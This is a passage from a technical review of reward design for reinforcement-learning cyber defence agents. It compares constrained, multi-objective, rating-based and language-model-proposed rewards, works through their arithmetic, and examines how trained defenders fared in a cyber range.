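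The simpler constrained method used less than a third of its restore budget. If restores are as useful as the unconstrained agents' behaviour suggests, a well-tuned multiplier should let the agents use nearly all of it. The smaller budget for restores without evidence may have been the limit, or the multiplier may have risen too high. With Silva's step size of 0.01, an agent that makes 355 restores raises the penalty by about 3 points in one update, while an agent that makes none lowers it by at most 0.5.

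Silva counts a restore whenever an agent selects that action. If the count includes commands that CAGE 4 dropped because the agent was still busy, the unconstrained agents caused less downtime than 355 completed restores would have.

### Unstable multipliers and bad episodes

In the three-policy example, never restoring and restoring often both score 20 points when the penalty is 1.6. Just below 1.6, the agent restores 50 times, which is over budget, so the multiplier rises. Just above 1.6, it never restores, so the multiplier falls. Training can swing between the two without settling on ten restores. Ramirez and colleagues found that the basic method failed to converge on their own example for a similar reason. Damping the multiplier's movements fixed the problem but added another setting to tune.

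A multiplier can also grow without limit. Roy's team trained an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and then replaced it with a feasible one. By then the multiplier was so large that learning collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the multipliers so that all the weights summed to 1. A defender could have the same problem if the designer required a minimum level of protection that the restore budget couldn't achieve against a strong attacker.

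Even when the multiplier settles, the budget holds only on average. A defender that restores 50 times in one episode out of five, and never in the other four, averages exactly ten restores per episode, so it meets the budget. It also averages 36 clean steps, compared with 30 for restoring selectively, so it is the better solution to the constrained problem as stated, even though users would face all 50 restores in a single episode.

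To make the limit hold in each episode, a designer can let the agent observe how much of its budget is left, as Silva's more elaborate agents do, and penalize it only when it goes over. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that sufficiently large penalties on over-budget episodes also limit how often those episodes occur. However, *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can make learning noisier and agents too conservative.

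Another approach is to check each action before the agent takes it. Silva's guard does this with a simple count. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) adds a logic solver to the agent's decision loop to verify that its actions meet safety and security requirements. Such checks can enforce a firm limit, but a defender that uses its last restore early in an attack has none left if it needs one later.

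Training can also target bad episodes by maximising CVaR, the average result in the worst few percent of episodes, or by setting a limit on it. In a simple version, the agent plays a batch of episodes and the algorithm updates the policy using only those with the lowest returns. This might reduce SP's high tail risk in MiniCAGE, but it discards most of the experience. With a 5% cut-off, a batch of 100 episodes leaves only five to learn from, so updates are noisy. Bates and colleagues leave CVaR training for cyber defence to future work. One version of Silva's elaborate design singles out the worst episode in every eight. He describes this as giving that episode more emphasis, but the formula he prints subtracts a tenth of the episode's learning signal, which would give it slightly less.

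### Keeping protection and user access separate

A penalty or a budget fixes the balance between protection and disruption before training. Multi-objective reinforcement learning scores the two separately and produces a set of policies with different balances. A policy belongs on the Pareto front if no other policy is better on one score without being worse on the other. Someone who knows the organisation's needs can then choose a policy from the front.

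O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, tried this on a modified CAGE 2. Their algorithm is a version of PPO that estimates separately how much each action improves each score, then combines the estimates with fixed weights. They first split the default reward into one score for attacker access and another for disruption from Impacts and restores. On the original network, agents always reached the maximum disruption score of zero, which requires no restores and no Impacts. This fits the earlier evidence that agents trained on the default reward in MiniCAGE made 86 restores per episode because they had learned poorly, not because the restores were necessary.

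O'Driscoll and colleagues then enlarged the network to nine user hosts and six enterprise servers, used the Meander attacker and ran episodes of 512 steps. With equal weights, the two-score agents learned about 30% faster than ordinary PPO agents and finished with about 17% more reward. Equal weights give the agents the same goal as the ordinary reward, so the gain must come from easier learning. They suggest that one of the two parts may be much easier to learn than the other.

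The main experiment set the whole default reward against a new score for user access. At each step, simulated users try to reach a randomly chosen machine, and the score counts the ports (connection points for services) that they can reach. A restore closes any ports that the defender has opened since the start of the episode. The researchers trained eleven policies, with weights that ran from protection only to access only in steps of 0.1. An appendix lists eleven pairs of scores that appear to be their averages, and these are three of them:

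| Weight on protection / access | Protection score | User access score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 / 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

The middle policy doubles access but also raises protection losses by about 70%, although O'Driscoll and colleagues describe the harm to protection as minimal. Moving from there to access only is clearly not worthwhile, since access rises by another 14% while protection losses almost quadruple. A designer who had to choose a single weight before training could easily have missed these trade-offs.

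The front is approximate, because each point comes from a single training run. The policy with a weight of 0.4 on access did worse on both scores than the one with a weight of 0.3, which can only be a failure of learning. The access score is also an imperfect measure of service. In CAGE 2, a defender opens new ports by placing decoys, so the score may include access to fake services that no real user needs.

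Weighted sums can also miss useful policies. In the three-policy example, no pair of weights selects the policy that restores selectively, for the same reason that no penalty does. Chebyshev scaling avoids this by comparing each policy with an ideal one and minimising its largest weighted shortfall. When O'Driscoll and colleagues tried it, some policies improved slightly, but more of them clustered at the extremes.

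Having several policies lets an operator change priorities during an attack. In one demonstration, the researchers switched from the protection-only policy to the access-only policy halfway through an episode, and the defender's behaviour changed to match. They also trained a single network that takes the desired scores as an input, which would be more convenient than separate policies. Its results were erratic and hardly changed with the requested scores, probably because the training method couldn't separate the effects of luck from those of good decisions in such a random environment. The network took about 48 hours to train, compared with 44 hours for eleven separate policies at four hours each.

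### Rewarding clean hosts and running services

The simplest way to include disruption is to make SP's condition stricter. The agent would earn +1 only if every host is clean and the required services are running, and 0 otherwise. The designer would not need to set a restore penalty, because the agent would forfeit the reward for as long as a restore kept a required service offline. In CAGE 4, where a restore takes five steps, the agent could forfeit up to 5 points per restore. A faster way of cleaning a host would automatically reduce this loss.

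Unlike SP, this reward would also discourage unnecessary restores when nobody is attacking, because the agent would lose a point for every step of downtime it caused.

The stricter goal may be harder to learn from because the agent meets it less often. Suppose that Yawning Titan runs in its standard order without decoys, and that a restore takes the host offline until the end of the step. An agent that restores the entry node in every step earned 100 points under SP but would now earn nothing. Even a perfect defender would earn a point only when it left a clean network alone and the attacker happened to be idle. It would need about ten steps to clean the network after each intrusion, so it would average only about one point per 100-step episode. If the defender moves first and has decoys, however, it can keep every host clean and online and earn the full 100.

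The service condition works well when the defender has a less disruptive alternative to restoring. When the defender has no such alternative, the designer could require only the essential services to run, or add a potential that rises as hosts become clean and services return. Requiring only essential services would also stop the agent from treating an outage on one office computer as seriously as one on the operational server.

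The evidence for this reward is indirect. None of the rewards that Bates and colleagues compared includes a service condition. O'Driscoll's agents learned from a measure of user access, and Hammar and Stadler's learned from a reward for keeping a service running, but in both cases the agents earned points for service even while an attacker was on the network. Those results therefore don't show whether an agent can learn from a reward given only when the network is both secure and usable.

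## Choosing the numbers and checking them

Designers who keep penalties in the reward usually choose their sizes by trial and error, training an agent, looking at its behaviour, changing a number and training again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward function tuned this way can overfit to one learning algorithm and its settings. The experts in the study also tended to judge each state and action separately, although an agent maximises its total reward over an episode.

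Some recent cyber defence studies instead start from ratings of each host, a table of action costs, or a language model's suggestions.

### Costs based on ratings of each host

Two studies from KTH Royal Institute of Technology use the same cost function. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) trained defenders in simulation. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defenders in a cyber range, a network of virtual machines running real software.

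Each type of host has ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At every step, the defender loses

- C for each host whose data the attacker has been able to read, and I for each host whose data it has been able to change
- A for each host the defender has shut down
- A/2 for each host the defender has cut off from other parts of the network.

| Host | Attacker has full access (C + I) | Host is shut down (A) | Break-even probability |
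|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Mail server | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Log server | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Office computer | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Certificate server | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| File server | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The last column, A / (C + I), is calculated from the ratings. It shows how likely an immediate takeover must be before shutting down a healthy host is worthwhile, considering that host alone. The defender should be much more certain of a takeover before shutting down an office computer than a web server. Shutting down a file server is never worthwhile just to protect that server, though it may stop an attack from spreading.

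These penalties recur at every step, so their total grows with the length of the disruption, unlike a one-off penalty for acting. The agents cannot switch a host back on, so shutting one down on a false alarm adds a much larger total penalty early in an episode than late in it. The simulator also keeps penalizing the defender for data the attacker has already reached, even after the defender shuts the host down, so acting improves the return only by preventing further losses.

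The ratings have a better basis than most penalties because they came from people outside the research team, the staff at the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration who designed the network scenario. But adding the ratings together assumes that a point of availability matters as much as a point of confidentiality or integrity. The researchers themselves assumed that the penalty for a partial disconnection should be half of A. Neither study trained agents with different numbers.

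### Weights for the stage of an attack

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, make the reward depend on how far an attack has progressed. Their defender has 29 actions, with costs from 0.01 for ordinary monitoring to 0.9 for rolling a machine back to an earlier snapshot. The agent earns a security score of 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if it stays where it is and 0 if it advances. The reward at stage k is

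αₖ × security score − βₖ × 0.1 × action cost

Phan and colleagues say that β should typically fall at later stages, so that the agent responds more aggressively when the danger is greater, but the values they list rise.

| Stage | α (security) | β (cost) | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Initial compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Privilege escalation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
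| Lateral movement | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| Command and control | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| Data theft | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The ratio in the last column determines how much security improvement justifies an action, and it hardly changes across stages. A rollback has to raise the expected security score by 0.09, whether during reconnaissance or data theft. The weights make late stages count for more overall, but they don't reduce the improvement needed to justify drastic action there.

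Phan and colleagues give no derivation for the 29 costs. The only alternative weights they tested set α and β to 1 at every stage. The defender kept 84.7% of attacks from reaching critical stages such as data theft with the stage weights, and 76.7% with the uniform weights. This measure doesn't depend on the reward, but the relative cost of acting is nearly the same in both versions, so a change in that cost is unlikely to explain the gain.

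### A separate charge for needless disruption

An action penalty is usually the same whether the alarm was real or false. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) separates the penalty for acting from the harm of acting unnecessarily. Its defender works in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and can place a decoy, isolate a host or do nothing.

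The reward subtracts 1 to 50 points for each successful attacker action, with 50 for an impact on the target service. It adds 10 to 25 points for defensive successes such as diverting the attacker into a decoy. It subtracts 1 point for isolating a host and 0.1 for each step afterwards, plus another 10 if the host was healthy.

If a host has probability b of being compromised, isolating it incurs an expected immediate penalty of 1 + 10(1 − b). It falls as the evidence of compromise strengthens, from 10 points when b is 10% to 2 points when b is 90%. The simulator can apply this penalty because it tracks which hosts are compromised. On a real network, someone would have to determine afterwards which isolations were mistakes.

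Doppalapudi and colleagues don't derive these numbers or test others. Their main result is also weak evidence about the reward, because their best defenders were language models that they didn't train on it. In a network of 1,010 hosts, the attacker achieved an impact in 15.2% of steps against a defender trained by reinforcement learning, and in none against the language model Llama-3.3-70B.

The study measures success independently of the reward, but its three published rates all concern the attacker's actions, and none reflects how many hosts the defender isolated. A defender could disconnect most of the network, the behaviour that the extra 10-point penalty is meant to discourage, and still do well on all three.

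### Rewards written by a language model

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to choose reward values. They gave it a description of Cyberwheel and an expert's reward function, and asked how to make the defender more proactive. The model proposed a reward of 20 points for each decoy, where the expert had set a penalty of 20. The researchers then asked for a version that kept some penalty for decoys, and the model set it at 5.

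The rewards also include recurring amounts, which continue after the action:

| Action | Expert baseline | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, then −1 per step | −5, then −1 per step |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, then +2 per step | −5, then −0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, then −2 per step | −10 |

The second proposal again penalizes decoys, but it can penalize doing nothing more. With 50 steps left and no discounting, the agent loses about 30 points under the printed formula by placing a decoy and about 55 by idling for a step. It should therefore place a decoy even if no attacker will ever touch it. Under the expert's reward, a decoy has to bring in more than 20 points to be worthwhile.

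The trained agents placed many decoys, though fewer than expected from these numbers. Before the attacker's first impact, decoys made up 35% to 40% of the actions of agents trained on the first proposal, when tested against two versions of the attacker. For agents trained on the second, the shares were 34% and 22%. An agent that followed the incentives perfectly would have placed decoys at nearly every step, so either the simulator limited decoy placement or training was incomplete.

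Mukherjee and colleagues compared the policies by the number of steps before the attacker's first impact, a measure that doesn't depend on the reward. In 95% of episodes, the attacker needed more steps than the number shown in the table, so a higher number is better for the defender.

| Defender's reward | Baseline attacker values | "Stealthy" values | "Aggressive" values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 15 | 13 | 10 |
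| First proposal | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Second proposal | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The column names are misleading because the attacker followed the same fixed strategy throughout, and only the points attached to its actions changed. The table therefore compares nine reward functions against one attacker. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the baseline defender against a baseline attacker and the second proposal against a stealthy or aggressive one, but their results can't support that advice because the three attackers behave identically.

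The differences are also fragile. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the two or three fastest attacks largely determine it. The comparison also leaves out any harm or expense the decoys cause, which is presumably why the expert penalised their use. The study shows that a language model can turn a word like "proactive" into numbers that change an agent's behaviour, but it provides little evidence that those numbers are better than an expert's.

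### Auditing a reward function

A designer can find many of these problems before training by doing some arithmetic and asking the people who run the network a few questions. The first step is to list how the penalties compare. Under the reward that Doppalapudi and colleagues use, the agent loses at least 55 points for isolating five healthy hosts, slightly more than for letting the attacker disrupt the target service once. In CAGE 2, one such disruption carries the same penalty as ten restores. Each comparison should include the points lost by doing nothing, which can reverse the apparent effect of a penalty, as it did for decoys.

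These rates can also be used to calculate how much risk of disaster a reward function accepts. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) calculated how often a car could crash before the reward function would favour staying parked over driving, and compared that rate with the record of human drivers. Their checks found flaws in nearly all of the published driving rewards they examined.

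The same method works for a suspicious host. Suppose there is a probability b that an attacker controls the host and will disrupt the target service unless the defender isolates it now. Otherwise, the host is healthy. With the numbers from the hierarchical defender, and ignoring bonuses and recurring costs, the two choices are equally good when

50b = 1 + 10(1 − b)

which gives b = 11/60, or about 18%. The designer can then ask an operator whether it would be right to leave a host connected when there is a 15% chance of losing the service. This is easier to answer than whether an impact should cost 50 points. If operators give a firm limit instead of a trade-off, a constraint may suit the task better.

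The designer can also write out a few sample episodes, ask experts to rank them without seeing the scores, and compare their ranking with the reward's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. In a simplified version, five episodes make ten pairs. If the experts and the reward agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, the score is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Scores range from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

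A high score is informative only if the sample includes bad behaviour that an agent might discover. For DeepStage, a useful pair of 50-step episodes would be one where the network stays clean and one where the attacker stays in the data-theft stage while the defender only monitors it. Holding an attacker at the same stage earns a security score of 0.5. With the printed weights, the defender earns 0.15 points per step in the clean episode and almost 1 point per step in the data-theft episode. The totals are 7.5 and about 50, although any expert would rank the clean episode higher.

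The trained DeepStage agents stopped most attacks before that stage, so they didn't learn to exploit this. The implementation may also differ from the printed formula, or training may not have found the policy that exploits it. The example still shows the mistake that Booth and colleagues describe. It makes sense to give a defensive success more weight when the attack is more advanced, but the same weight also rewards the defender for letting the attack stay at that more advanced stage.

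Degenerate policies are often simple enough to score by hand. A designer can start with a defender that never acts, one that acts at every step, one that shuts down the whole network, and one that repeatedly lets the attacker in and evicts it. The designer should also score each policy on an episode with no attacker. The second decoy reward fails this test because it favours placing decoys on a quiet network. The hierarchical reward needs checking too, since the defender can earn 15 points each time an attacker hits a decoy but earns nothing when the network is quiet.

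None of these checks can show whether an agent will learn the behavior that the reward favors. The CAGE 2 agents that restored hosts in 86 of 100 steps were losing points under the reward they were trained on. The designer also has to examine the agent's actions after training.

### When trained defenders leave the simulator

The cyber range study shows how a defender can cause more harm than the attack. Nyberg and colleagues ran two-hour attacks on a network of 37 virtual machines, with simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. The attacker was an automated tool called Lore, which either took the fastest path to a payroll server ("guided") or chose machines more randomly ("exploratory"). The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut a host down or cut it off from other subnets.

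One agent had trained in a simulator with perfect alerts, and another in a simulator where 1% of possible attack signs were falsely present and 1% of real ones were missing. The researchers also tested a fixed rule that acted on every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience of analysing logs. The table compares their average total costs with those of the same kinds of defender in the MAL Simulator. Lower costs are better, but the simulated episodes were longer, so costs can only be compared within a column.

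| Defender | Simulator, perfect alerts | Simulator, noisy alerts | Range, guided attacker | Range, exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 81,009 | 81,336 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 6,147 | 61,653 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 6,501 | 62,453 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with noisy alerts | 9,614 | 60,355 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | – | – | 2,956 | 2,875 |

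In the simulator, every active defender did better than doing nothing. In the range, the fixed rule and the agent trained with perfect alerts did worse than doing nothing against both attackers, and also in trials without simulated staff. The agent trained with noisy alerts did better than doing nothing only against the exploratory attacker. The human defenders did slightly worse than doing nothing against the guided attacker, though only three of them faced it.

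The cost function was the same in both places, so the reversal must come from other differences. The simulated attackers searched the whole network, so shutting hosts down early prevented large losses. The guided attacker took few machines. If the cost function is applied at each of the 240 half-minute checks, this attacker did as much damage when left alone as holding 1.7 office computers for the full two hours. The agent trained with perfect alerts responded with shutdowns and disconnections that were equivalent to switching off nearly ten office computers.

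False alerts made this worse. When simulated staff were working, each possible sign of attack appeared falsely in about 3.3% of steps, compared with none in one agent's training and 1% in the other's. Adding noise to training cut the total penalty against the guided attacker by more than half, without changing the reward. A designer who saw only the excessive shutdowns might have raised the penalty for them, although the main problem was unrealistic alerts in training.

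Which defender looks best still depends on what the reward includes. Against the guided attacker, the agent trained with perfect alerts lost 1,435 points to attacks, while the people lost 2,141. But the agent lost another 11,770 points for its defensive actions, compared with 815 for the people. A score that counted only compromised hosts would have ranked the most disruptive defender above the people, who lost far fewer points overall.

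Nyberg and colleagues also recalculated the results with different weights on attack and defence costs, without retraining the agents. Their text and formula are inconsistent about which end of the scale stands for which priority, but the published averages are enough to calculate the break-even weights. With simulated staff and the guided attacker, attack costs would have to count for 3.4 times as much before the agent trained with noisy alerts beat doing nothing. Against the exploratory attacker, the same agent would still beat doing nothing if attack costs counted for about 29% less. The best weighting for one attacker can therefore be badly wrong for another, even on the same network.

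Some failures had nothing to do with the reward values. The first version of the command to cut off a host also stopped it from sending alerts, so the defender could not see what happened there. Simulated staff turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. A monitoring program was missing by mistake from the machine where the attacker entered, so the defender could never remove the attacker completely, although it could in the simulator. The attack tool also malfunctioned for several rounds. The researchers credited their defenders with stopping it until they tested a defender that did nothing and the attacks still failed.

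Nyberg and colleagues trained no agents on sparse rewards, so their study can't show whether SP or a priced reward transfers better. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning also raised costs for all the defenders in the simulator, where they had trained only against simpler attackers. A policy can therefore do worse against a new opponent even in the simulator where it was trained.

### Guidance from practitioners

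Drawing on their November 2025 specialist workshop, Hicks and colleagues advise designers to define the defensive goal and the measures of success before building anything, and then document why the reward fits that goal. They favour a simple reward that is sparse but reachable, with few built-in rules about how to defend. If learning is difficult, they suggest starting with a small network and enlarging it during training.

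They also recommend tracking which hosts the attacker reaches and where the defender acts. They divide the gap between simulators and real systems into a virtualisation gap, which covers the network, users and attackers, and a modelling gap, which covers observations, actions, timing and rewards. In the cyber range, the staff who switched machines back on were part of the virtualisation gap, and the disconnection that silenced alerts was part of the modelling gap, so better-chosen penalties would not have fixed either problem.

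The comparison of sparse and dense rewards by Bates and colleagues ends with four recommendations:

1. Use sparse, goal-aligned rewards by default, but avoid ones that depend only on a bad outcome, and remember that a reward's sign can affect learning.
2. Evaluate agents with a ground truth score as well as the reward.
3. Randomise whether the attacker or the defender moves first in each step.
4. Report performance in the worst episodes and how much results vary within and between training runs.

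Hicks and Bates co-wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement on sparse rewards isn't independent confirmation. The workshop paper also reports themes from a discussion without showing how many of the 25 specialists supported each one.

The first recommendation is the least well supported for costly actions, because the sparse rewards in the comparison had no term for service to users. The second has strong support, but a ground truth score requires information that real defenders lack. Bates and colleagues intend the score for training and evaluation in a simulator. A cyber range can provide something similar, since Lore logs the machines it has taken over.

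The third recommendation is only a small step towards realism. The fourth would make results like those of the language-model studies easier to judge. Mukherjee and colleagues report figures for the fastest attacks but no variation between training runs, and Doppalapudi and colleagues evaluated every defender with one random seed for 20 episodes.
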